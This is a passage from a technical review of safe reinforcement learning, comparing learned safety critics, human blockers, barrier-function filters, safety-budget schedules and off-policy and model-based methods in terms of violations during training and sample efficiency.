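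The agent failed quite often at the start, even when the permitted failure probability was zero. The authors attribute this to errors in the untrained critic. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 interactions. Because the environment reports only whether a failure has occurred, they consider zero failures impossible for an agent that learns entirely from its own experience.

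They also prove that if the limit tightens at a suitable rate, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of interactions. At that rate of growth, a run 100 times as long would have about 10 times as many failures. The result omits constant factors, so it can't be used to predict how many failures the first run will have.

The three methods differ mainly in when they meet danger:

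| Method | Interactions before the task | Violations before the task | Included in the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | 50,000 to 1 million | Plotted as rates, without totals | No |
| Recovery RL | 6,000 to 20,000 | 363 to 3,466 violating states | No |
| Conservative Safety Critics | None required | None required | Yes, all failures in training count |

### Why a learned shield fails when it is most needed

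Suppose the vase robot has never touched a vase, so $c=0$ in all its stored interactions. A critic that assigns every action a value of zero then satisfies the Bellman equation with no training error, but it would let the robot drive into a vase. A learned shield has to be trained on examples of the danger it is meant to prevent.

A new network can also be too cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the critic initially expected most actions to fail and rejected many safe ones. Such errors can persist because the robot never sees the outcomes of actions it didn't take.

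More training doesn't completely remove the problem. As the policy improves, it commits fewer violations, so the latest data contain fewer of them for the critic to learn from. A faster or more aggressive policy also reaches unfamiliar states, where the critic has to extrapolate. Because the policy is trained to maximize reward among the actions the critic allows, it can also learn to exploit dangerous actions that the critic wrongly allows.

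Recovery RL provides some evidence of how shields fail in practice. In at least 95% of the cases where the block-lifting agent toppled a block, the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger in those cases, perhaps too late, and the recovery policy couldn't prevent the accident. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all. That critic was trained on 6,000 interactions and estimated danger from camera images.

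An engineer can avoid this circularity by supplying a hand-written shield or a known safe backup policy in advance, as Wendl and colleagues do. Without either, a method can only try to make the critic's mistakes less harmful or less frequent.

### ProSh: a bound that depends on the critic's error

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) takes the first approach. Its method, ProSh, gives the agent a safety budget, and a violation here means an expected safety cost above that budget. The agent tracks the remaining budget and considers it when choosing its next action.

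ProSh doesn't simply block a risky action. It mixes the proposed behaviour with a learned backup policy until the expected safety cost fits the remaining budget. Leaving discounting aside, if the proposal has an expected safety cost of $t$, the backup policy $b$, and the remaining budget is $x$, the agent uses the backup with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{t-x}{t-b}.$$

Suppose the vase robot's proposed route has six expected contacts, its backup route has 0.5, and the budget is two. Then $\lambda=4/5.5$, so the robot takes the backup route about 73% of the time and averages two contacts. A conventional shield would always block the proposed route, which is faster, and leave part of the budget unused.

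These values come from a learned critic, which can be wrong. If its largest error is $\Delta$, ProSh guarantees

$$J_c(\pi)\le d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

throughout training, provided the initial budget is at least what the critic considers achievable. This is more informative than a guarantee that assumes a perfect critic, but it requires great accuracy. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, the possible excess is $200\Delta$. An error of 0.05, on a scale that can reach 100, allows an excess of 10, which would double the budget used in most of the experiments. To keep the excess below 1, the error would have to stay below 0.005. $\Delta$ is also the largest error over all states and actions, so one misjudged corner of the room can determine the whole bound.

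ProSh performed much better in practice than the bound alone would suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 10 on four and 5 on the other two. It always stayed within the budget on two running tasks, and did so after the first few training steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two hardest navigation tasks, its average cost stayed below the budget, though the spread across runs extended partly above it. ProSh also earned less reward on these two tasks than CPO and FOCOPS, which both exceeded the budget.

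The experiments used only three random seeds per task, which can leave wide uncertainty, as the CRAX results showed. The rival methods ran with their software's standard settings. The authors leave safety in the earliest stage of training for future work, but suggest keeping a larger reserve while the critic is inaccurate. This would presumably reduce early reward.

ProSh uses some interactions to improve its safety critic's estimates, alternating ordinary episodes with ones in which the backup policy takes over partway through. These interactions still help somewhat with learning the task, because ProSh stores every step and trains all its networks on the same data. Premise 4 therefore applies only in part.

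### Remembering falls and predicting them earlier

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) changes what the critic predicts and which examples it is trained on, to make it more reliable. The critic estimates whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps. After an episode, the program can label every step by checking whether a fall followed within that period, so a single fall provides many labelled examples of danger.

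The method stores safe and unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of every training batch from the unsafe ones, so the critic keeps training on old falls even after the robot has almost stopped falling. Ray and colleagues had warned that an agent without stored experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them. A separate store of falls reduces that need, although the robot must still fall often enough to fill it.

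Five networks make each prediction, and the method gives most weight to the more pessimistic ones. If the combined estimate is too low, the shield changes the proposed action just enough to improve it. When the networks disagree strongly, the shield intervenes less firmly, which avoids large corrections based on a guess but weakens protection in unfamiliar situations.

Ju and colleagues trained the critic on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. They compared it with a predictor based on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots:

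| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of warning before a fall | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the new critic gives about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. But it misses more than twice as large a share of dangers on uneven ground, so it is less reliable where the robot needs more help.

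The absolute percentages are hard to interpret because the paper also reports an overall accuracy of 62% on flat ground, whereas error rates of 8.0% and 7.4%, as the paper defines them, would imply about 92%. The figures are therefore better for comparing the two predictors than for estimating how often either would fail.

A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance between safety and reward. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious on new terrain.

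The main tests measure how well the finished controller handles disturbances, not how many times it fell during training. All training took place in simulation, so the results support using the critic to protect a deployed robot but don't show that a physical robot could learn this way with few accidents.

### Human labels and the Pong calculation

People can also help an agent learn to avoid catastrophes without first causing any, because they recognise many dangers before anything goes wrong. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play old Atari video games and block every action that would cause what the researchers defined as a catastrophe. In Pong, for example, the person kept the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. A neural network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person. Its training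 data included attempted catastrophes, although none had actually happened.

The expense moves from accidents to human time:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

$C$ is the total time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts the blocker needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

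$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\text{ seconds, or about }4.4\text{ hours.}$$

This was enough for the blocker to stop every catastrophe while the agent mastered the game. Without retraining, the blocker also worked on agents of other designs, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The same 4.4 hours could therefore serve several training runs.

The low total depended on an incompetent agent. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area and tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent that good, the same 120 examples would have taken

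$$0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6\text{ million seconds, or about }110\text{ days}$$

of continuous watching. At eight hours a day, that is 333 working days.

An agent that quickly learns to avoid danger can make its own blocker harder to train, because the blocker learns from the agent's dangerous attempts and there are fewer of them. Better sample efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce every kind of training effort, even though the agent needs fewer interactions to learn the task. The blocker may still be necessary, because one dangerous attempt in 100,000 is too many if it causes a serious injury.

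However, faster learning can shorten human oversight when some hazards appear only late in a task, because the person must keep watching until the agent reaches them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent until it had reached every dangerous ledge in another game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take at least a year.

One solution is to seek out danger while someone is there to stop it. In the Recovery RL dataset for the surgical robot, one interaction in nine was a violation, because the program steered towards obstacles. At that ratio, collecting 120 violations at 0.8 seconds per observation would take about 15 minutes. However, the robot actually hit the obstacles, whereas a human blocker would have had to intervene just before each contact.

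These experiments date from early in deep reinforcement learning, and current agents would give different values of $\rho$. In a game with more varied dangers, the blocker greatly reduced the number of catastrophes but didn't prevent them all.

### An agent that keeps forgetting the danger

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could replace the blocker. Their agents first trained under human supervision, then continued without any blocking. In Pong, each catastrophe in this second phase carried a penalty larger than the most the agent could earn in a whole game. The agent learned to avoid the forbidden area most of the time, but it never completely stopped entering it.

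To find out why, the researchers measured how often a blocked agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe. They switched off learning, the random element in the agent's choices, or both. The results, in attempts per episode, were:

| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses actions with some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

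Removing the randomness didn't reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, and doing both eliminated them. The researchers conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes rose from one in a billion to three in ten.

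The total number of violations then keeps growing as long as the agent learns, even if its violation rate is low. A blocker that has finished training doesn't have this problem, since new data no longer change it. But it has to remain in place, and it can't learn about new hazards without another round of labels. Ju and colleagues store falls separately to try to let a critic keep learning without forgetting.

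### Ways to reduce human labelling

In human–AI copilot driving, a person supervises a learning car and takes over when something looks dangerous. Each takeover marks a risky situation and demonstrates a better action, and the person doesn't have to label the rest of the drive. If the person can follow a robot at ten actions a second, the time per observation falls from 0.8 to 0.1 seconds. Collecting the Pong examples would then take 33 minutes instead of 4.4 hours. But if only one observation in 100,000 contained a dangerous attempt, collecting the same number of examples would still take two weeks of continuous attention.

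Calling the person only when necessary would save more of their time. Saunders and colleagues suggest asking for help near known hazards or in unfamiliar situations, but the program that decides when to ask must never miss a new danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues also suggest having their critic call a person when the recovery policy is likely to fail. This could help in the block-lifting task, where the recovery policy was usually active before an accident. On the surgical robot, the critic would not have called anyone in time.

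People can also judge a whole trajectory at once. If one crossing in ten is unsafe and training a safety critic requires 120 unsafe crossings, someone would have to judge 1,200 crossings. At five seconds per fast replay, that would take 100 minutes, whereas labelling all 200 steps of each crossing at 0.8 seconds per step would take 53 hours.

Each of these labels carries less information. If a person labels a crossing safe, every step in it was safe, but if they label it unsafe, the critic still has to work out which of the 200 steps was unsafe, usually by comparing many crossings. It might need more than 120 unsafe examples to do this, which would use up some of the saving. Feedback on a finished crossing also comes too late to prevent an accident, so it suits recorded or simulated data better than a robot's first attempts among real vases.

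More recent work tries to learn more from each human contribution. *SEVI* learns from remote-control recordings, each of which marks a danger and shows how to escape it. Another 2026 method combines people's preferences between behaviours with their reasons. Saunders and colleagues had already proposed adding explanations to labels, since a reason such as "too close to the vase" could apply to many situations the person has never seen.

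## When restricting exploration slows learning and when it speeds it up

Once a shield has been trained, any further conflict between safety and sample efficiency must come from how it restricts the agent. A shield that blocks only disastrous actions can save the agent many wasted attempts, but one that also blocks harmless actions can keep it from finding the reward.

In this section, a violation is a fall, a collision or another exit from the safe region. In the part on safety budgets, we count unsafe steps instead.

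### A robot beside a cliff

Suppose a robot has to cross this grid, and gets a reward only at the goal:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | | | |
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 3 | | | | |
| Row 4 | Cliff | Cliff | Cliff | Goal |

The robot can move only right or down, so every route to the goal takes three moves in each direction. Ten of the 20 possible routes cross the cliff. An untrained robot chooses between right and down at random until it reaches column 4, where it can only go down. Half its attempts end in a fall, after about 4.1 moves on average, and the other half reach the goal in six. It therefore needs about 10.1 moves for each success.

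An exact shield turns the robot right whenever it is about to step off the cliff. The ten safe routes remain, and every attempt reaches the goal in six moves. The shield saves more interactions when the cliff is longer. On a grid eight columns wide, only 9% of unshielded attempts succeed, and each success takes about 65 interactions, compared with ten with the shield.

Now suppose the engineer adds a safety margin. The shield also forbids the three cells directly above the cliff, and it ends the attempt if the robot tries to enter one. Four routes remain, and the robot finds one of them on 31% of its attempts. If the margin also extends sideways, it covers the goal, which is next to a cliff cell, so no route remains and further training can't help.

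| Shield | Safe routes left | Random attempts that succeed | Interactions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% | 10.1 |
| Exact, turns the robot right | 10 | 100% | 6 |
| Margin above the cliff, ends the attempt | 4 | 31% | 12.4 |
| Margin on all sides | 0 | 0% | Never succeeds |

The shield with four routes slows the robot down because a blocked move leaves it with no way to continue towards the reward. If the shield turned the robot right instead of stopping it, every attempt would again succeed in six moves, so the number of routes doesn't determine the speed of learning by itself.

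These figures are for a robot that hasn't learned anything yet. A robot that remembers where it fell would soon avoid the cliff without a shield, so the exact shield's advantage shrinks during training.

### When a shield preserves the best policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an exact shield does not lower the best reward an agent can eventually reach. This "perfect" filter replaces any action that could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. It leaves all other actions unchanged, so the agent can still take any safe route.

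The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent's filtered behaviour is safe whatever policy it tries, and every safe policy remains available because the filter never alters a safe action. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment.

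In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. But the theorem covers only the final result of learning and does not bound the number of interactions needed to reach it. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts inside the safe region. A filter with an unnecessary margin changes some safe actions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

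### Shields derived from known dynamics

An engineer who knows a robot's speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $b$ can calculate its stopping distance, $v^2/2b$. If the vase robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and about 6 centimetres from half that speed. A rule that starts braking 20 centimetres from a vase therefore acts too late at the higher speed and earlier than necessary at the lower one.

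A control barrier function makes such a rule gradual. The engineer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the version that Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use, each action has to satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le1 .$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative, so the robot stays in the safe region. At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction $a$ to the agent's proposed command $u_t$ that satisfies the inequality:

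$$\min_a \|a\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(s_t)+g(s_t)(u_t+a)\big)\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t).$$

Here $f$ predicts the next state without any command, and $g$ gives the effect of a command. Cheng and colleagues also allow the inequality to be violated, with a heavy penalty, in case no available command satisfies it.

Suppose $h$ is the distance to a vase minus 20 centimetres, and the robot can set its speed directly. When the robot is 60 centimetres away, $h$ is 40. With $\eta=0.25$, $h$ may fall to 30 in one step, so the robot can advance by up to 10 centimetres. The filter leaves a proposed move of 6 centimetres unchanged and shortens one of 15 to 10. When $h$ is down to 4, the limit is 1 centimetre. With $\eta=1$ the robot could drive straight to the boundary, and with $\eta=0$ it could never get any closer to the vase. A small $\eta$ can therefore make the filter over-cautious even when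 $h$ describes the safe region perfectly.

The predictions also have to be accurate. Cheng and colleagues gave their filter a model of a pendulum whose mass and length were both 40% too large. They corrected the model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and tightened the inequality by that uncertainty. As more data arrived, the uncertainty fell and the filter became less restrictive. A hand-written filter can contain a learned part, but that part learns from the same interactions as the task policy.

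*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous-time version that limits how fast $h$ can fall, with an allowance for the worst likely disturbance. It can handle curved boundaries, such as the edge of a round obstacle, efficiently enough to run on a moving robot, whereas the version from Cheng and colleagues requires flat boundaries.

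### Where the 30–60% figure comes from

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* states that these filters reduce the number of samples by 30–60% on inverted pendulum and car-following tasks, compared with methods that have no shield. It cites Cheng and colleagues and Emam and colleagues for this figure, but neither study states such a percentage.

Cheng and colleagues compared agents with and without a filter. On the pendulum task, the filtered agents quickly came close to the best solution, while the unfiltered ones got there later and only in some runs. In the car-following task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars and had to save fuel without getting too close to the others. The filter helped TRPO learn faster, but the other algorithm, DDPG, failed to find a good policy with or without it. The filtered agents had no violations on either task,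 whereas almost every unfiltered car-following trial had collisions, even late in training.

The study presents these results as learning curves, and the percentage may be an estimate from them. A run that never finds a good policy has no sample count to compare, so a single range leaves out these runs, which are an important part of the result.

The study by Emam and colleagues can't support the figure, because every method in its sample-efficiency comparison had a barrier filter and none of its tasks was a pendulum. The claim that filters speed up learning on these two tasks therefore rests on one study, which doesn't give the size of the effect. The review also warns that barrier filters "can severely restrict exploration", especially when the safe region is small or an uncertain model makes the filter conservative.

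In separate work on drones, *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a filter that plans several steps ahead and accepts an action only if a safe continuation exists. Training with the filter significantly improved sample efficiency and eliminated violations during training. They attribute the faster learning to the agent spending its time in safe states instead of crashing. They also used the filter to reject starting positions from which it could find no safe plan. An episode that starts in an unrecoverable position uses up interactions without teaching the drone much about its task.

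### Learning from a corrected action

When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can record either the action the agent proposed or the corrected one. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the proposed action in Recovery RL. Cheng and colleagues argue that the next policy should build on the correction, so if the agent proposes an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next policy starts from the successful steering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an on-policy algorithm has to record the proposed action, while an off-policy one can use either.

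Whether the policy update includes the filter's corrections can determine whether the agent learns anything useful. In the car-following task that Emam and colleagues used, the filter sometimes made the car brake or accelerate sharply. An algorithm that ignored these corrections had to learn them as sudden jumps in the car's behaviour, and in several of its ten trials it never found a useful policy. Including the corrections made learning much faster. On a navigation task with round obstacles, where the corrections changed smoothly, including them made little difference.

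Filtering during training can also leave the agent too cautious later. Emam and colleagues tested their navigation robot in 200 new arrangements of obstacles. After training with the filter, it reached the goal in only 17% of them, because it still gave low values to the places where the old obstacles had been. A robot that had trained without obstacles or a filter reached the goal in 81%. Leaving future corrections out of the value estimates raised the filtered robot's success rate to 63%, even though the filter stayed active throughout training.

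Another option is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results this way. The penalty also makes the agent less dependent on the filter, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

### A filter in a crowd

The same penalty slowed learning in an experiment by Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*. A simulated vehicle had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. It received a positive reward only on the far side and was penalized for collisions.

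Their filter calculates a danger index for each obstacle from its distance $D$ and the rate $\dot D$ at which that distance changes:

$$\varphi=D_{\min}^2-D^2-w\dot D .$$

$D_{\min}$ is the required distance and $w$ is a positive weight, so the index $\varphi$ rises when an obstacle is close or approaching fast. When $\varphi$ is positive, the filter requires it to fall at a rate of at least $\eta\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is negative, the filter does nothing, so the vehicle has more freedom than under a barrier condition that applies everywhere.

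Chen and Liu measured how many episodes each method needed before its average reward over 20 episodes reached 1,900. They counted a run that never got there as 1,000 episodes, and averaged ten runs per method. The success and collision rates come from separate training runs of 50 episodes:

| Method | Episodes | Interactions | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 (never reached) | 1 million | 2% | 31.7% |
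| Filter | 254 | 240,000 | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 331 | 320,000 | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| Filter, improved directions | 245 | 230,000 | 68.6% | 1.4% |
| Filter, novelty bonus | 23 | 6,183 | 71.4% | 1.4% |
| Filter, corrections as demonstrations | 26 | 8,464 | 89.8% | 0.8% |

Chen and Liu describe the basic combination of a filter and reinforcement learning as usually not sample-efficient when rewards are sparse, but it needed at most about a quarter as many interactions as learning without a filter ($k \le 0.24$ in the earlier notation). It also had a collision rate per episode about 40 times lower. Safety and sample efficiency improved together here, contrary to premise 4.

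The agent learned more slowly with the basic filter than with the improved versions because obstacles often pushed the vehicle back and it got stuck near the start, where it was safe but earned nothing. About half its episodes ended this way. The average of 254 episodes may mostly reflect a few such runs, since two failures out of ten would account for 200 of them. The unfiltered agent got stuck even more often. After repeated collisions, it learned to stay where the obstacles couldn't reach it, so an agent can become over-cautious even without a filter.

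Chen and Liu tried three remedies:

- They predicted where nearby obstacles would move and changed the filter to prefer directions that would stay clear. The vehicle got stuck less often, but learning was hardly faster.
- They rewarded the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. One neural network learned to predict another's output, and its error, which is larger in unfamiliar states, became a bonus. Without the filter, the same bonus raised the collision rate to about 48%, and the agent never reached the target.
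- They stored the filter's corrections as expert demonstrations and trained the policy on a fixed mixture of these and the agent's own actions. This gave the highest success rate.

The target required 20 episodes by definition, so averages of 23 and 26 are close to the fastest possible. Adding random noise to the policy's parameters left the average at 251 episodes, so the kind of exploration also mattered. *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) similarly combines a barrier function with a strategy that seeks out promising unknown states, and proves that the combination is sample efficient.

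More restriction did not always make the vehicle safer. With a probabilistic shield that Chen and Liu tested for comparison, the vehicle avoided a collision but failed to reach the goal in 80.4% of episodes, and the collision rate was 5.8%, higher than with their own filter. Their filter still allowed some collisions because obstacles sometimes closed in from several directions and left no safe command. The perfect filter in the theorem by Oh and colleagues may not exist in such situations.

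### Changing the safety budget during training

CMDP methods can also vary how much they restrict the agent by changing the safety budget during training. Simmer starts with a strict budget and relaxes it, while the Extra Safety Budget method (ESB-CPO) starts with a loose budget and tightens it.

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) designed Simmer after noticing that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. On Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They also developed two versions that adjust the budget automatically, raising it when the agent is comfortably safe and lowering it after too many violations. One uses a controller to follow a planned schedule, and the other learns when to move between a few fixed levels.

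Adding Simmer to a PID Lagrangian method generally reduced safety cost during training on Safety Gym, with similar final reward, though an initial burst of violations remained. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction comes "at the expense of sample efficiency", since the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each safety budget.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, worry that strict limits early in training can trap the agent in a poor policy. A robot that avoids obstacles too carefully may settle on a long detour, whereas one that first finds the direct route can learn to make it safe afterwards. ESB-CPO therefore loosens CPO's constraint when a policy update moves away from unsafe states. In states where the agent has far exceeded its budget, the size of this allowance is approximately

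$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{expected future safety cost},$$

where $\alpha$ falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. The multiplier is 9 when $\alpha=0.9$, 1 when $\alpha=0.5$ and about 0.1 when $\alpha=0.1$.

On four simulated tasks, ESB-CPO roughly matched or exceeded the reward of the best other safe method, and its final safety cost was within the limit or close to it. On a drone task, its safety cost early in training was almost as high as that of TRPO, which ignores safety. In a direct comparison with ordinary CPO, ESB-CPO earned much more reward but had a slightly higher safety cost.

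In one of the four tasks, Xu and colleagues set the limit for a four-legged robot close to the average safety cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the constraint ruled out very little. ESB-CPO approached TRPO's reward, but some of the other safe methods did much worse. The limit itself can't explain that difference, so the way those methods enforced it must have held back learning.

Suppose the vase robot uses its whole budget on each of 400 crossings. The following invented schedules all end at 25 unsafe steps per crossing:

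| Crossings | Fixed budget | Rising budget | Falling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 10 | 55 |
| 101–200 | 25 | 15 | 45 |
| 201–300 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| 301–400 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total unsafe steps | 10,000 | 7,000 | 16,000 |

The rising budget avoids 3,000 unsafe steps, as many as the final limit allows in 120 crossings. If the strict start delays learning by more than 120 crossings, the robot takes more unsafe steps in total than it would with a fixed budget. The falling budget adds 6,000 unsafe steps, so its total matches that of a fixed budget only if a robot with a fixed budget would need 640 crossings to reach the same reward.

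Neither study counts violations up to a common level of reward, so their results don't show whether the two methods fall above or below these thresholds. In CRAX, the first half of training was unconstrained, which is the extreme case of a falling budget, and this helped on only one task.

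## Replay, learned models and adaptive sampling

The safety budget affects how much danger an agent faces in each episode. An agent can also reduce its total exposure by learning more from each interaction, so that it needs fewer episodes. It can reuse stored interactions, practise inside a learned model of the environment, or collect large batches of data only when it needs them.

In this section, a violation means an average safety cost above the budget. We count collisions and similar incidents separately, as unsafe events.

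### Storing a collision instead of repeating it

SAC-Lagrangian, the method that Yang and colleagues build on, adds a Lagrangian weight to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. After each interaction, it stores the state, action, reward, safety cost and next state in a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch from the buffer and moves its safety estimate for each stored action towards

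$$c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a').$$

The safety cost $c$ and the next state $s'$ come from the buffer and stay valid when the policy changes, because they describe what the environment did. Only the next action $a'$ has to come from the current policy, and the computer can calculate it without moving the robot. The record of a vase the robot hit on its tenth crossing can therefore still improve the safety estimate on its 400th.

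Replay buffers have a limited size, however. *CRAX* keeps only the most recent million interactions in its off-policy runs of 500 million steps, partly because older ones would come from very different policies. A collision therefore drops out of the buffer after 0.2% of the run, and if the robot has no others in that time, the buffer contains no collisions. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem by storing falls separately.

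### Why an agent with replay can still be unsafe

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that SAC-Lagrangian can severely underestimate safety cost and exceed its cost limit. The policy is trained to favor actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost is underestimated.

Suppose the vase robot can choose between five routes that each cause three contacts per crossing. Each estimate is off by one contact, equally likely to be too high or too low. In 31 cases out of 32, the lowest of the five estimates is therefore two contacts. If the budget is 2.5 contacts, the robot then appears to be within it, and the method lowers the weight on safety when it should raise it. The Bellman equation then spreads the error to earlier states.

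Errors in the reward estimate do less harm than errors in the safety estimate. If the robot overestimates the reward of every route by the same amount, it still picks the best one. The safety estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the method compares it with a fixed budget.

Exploration causes a second problem. In an on-policy method, a constraint on the policy also limits safety cost during training. An off-policy agent may collect data with a more exploratory policy, and SAC-Lagrangian has no separate limit on that policy's behavior.

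Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, addresses the first problem by training several safety estimates and using

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

If three networks predict one, two and three contacts, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. With $k=2$, CAL uses an estimate of about 3.6 contacts. CAL also adds to the weight a term that grows with the current estimated violation, much like the proportional term in PID control. On two button-pressing tasks from Safety Gym, CAL with $k=0$ never settled within the budget, while too large a $k$ reduced reward. Wu and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, CAL reaches about the same final reward as leading on-policy methods with far fewer interactions and violations.

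They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform that could change its bidding policy only once a week. Each policy generated 51.2 million bidding records before the next update. In the fourth week, CAL missed the advertisers' target return 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. Bad bids don't physically harm anyone, but a fleet of robots that could receive new software only once a week would present the same difficulty.

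*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* presents COX-Q, which explores by shifting the agent's actions towards promising alternatives. It limits the size of each shift so that the estimated safety cost stays within the budget. If the estimate is already over budget, COX-Q allows only shifts that should not increase it. It also makes smaller shifts when recent interactions have been too unsafe.

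The paper includes a direct count of unsafe events during training. A simulated car learned to overtake on a highway and to turn left at two kinds of junction without traffic lights. Each method had 512,000 interactions per scenario, followed by 2,000 test drives. The totals below combine collisions and drives off the road in all three scenarios, leaving out the first 5,120 training steps of each:

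| Method | Reuses old data | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID weight | No | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Yes | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | Yes | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | Yes | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | Yes | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

SAC-Lagrangian had 63% fewer unsafe events in training than the on-policy method, and its final policy was also much safer. More efficient use of data went together with safer training here, even though SAC-Lagrangian has no special protection while it explores. ORAC, which explores optimistically without a limit on safety cost during training, had twice as many unsafe events as SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC's good test result is partly due to caution, since about one test drive in six ran out of time.

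The differences between the three safest learners are less certain because each method was trained only once per scenario. None of the three would be safe enough for a public road, since even COX-Q had an unsafe event about every 330 steps.

On five simulated navigation tasks, COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference. The agents met hazards so rarely that their safety estimates were too low early in training, and they went over budget both while learning and in tests. *SGPC* (2026), from November, gives SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, a nearby safer policy as a reference and pulls the main policy towards it.

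### One training cycle with a world model

A replay buffer contains only what the robot has already done. With a world model, the robot can also estimate what would happen if it did something else. A typical training cycle for the vase robot has five steps:

1. The robot makes one real crossing with its current policy and stores the 200 interactions.
2. The program trains several models on all the stored data. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action.
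3. The program simulates many crossings with these models and adds up the predicted reward and contacts.
4. It improves the policy on the simulated crossings, subject to the safety budget.
5. The robot makes its next real crossing with the new policy.

If the program simulates 1,000 crossings for every real one, the policy gets 200,000 steps of simulated practice for every 200 steps on the real floor, and contacts in simulation cause no damage.

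The program trains several models because their disagreement indicates how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose the robot has never driven through a narrow gap, and five models predict 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 contacts there. The average is two, which equals the budget, so a robot that planned with the average would drive through. A pessimistic robot would use the highest prediction, six, and stay out until more data brought the predictions closer together.

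Many methods assume the best plausible reward and the worst plausible safety cost. A robot that was pessimistic about reward would never try an unfamiliar route that might be faster. If the route turns out to be slower, the robot only loses some time, whereas too much optimism about safety could lead it to break a vase.

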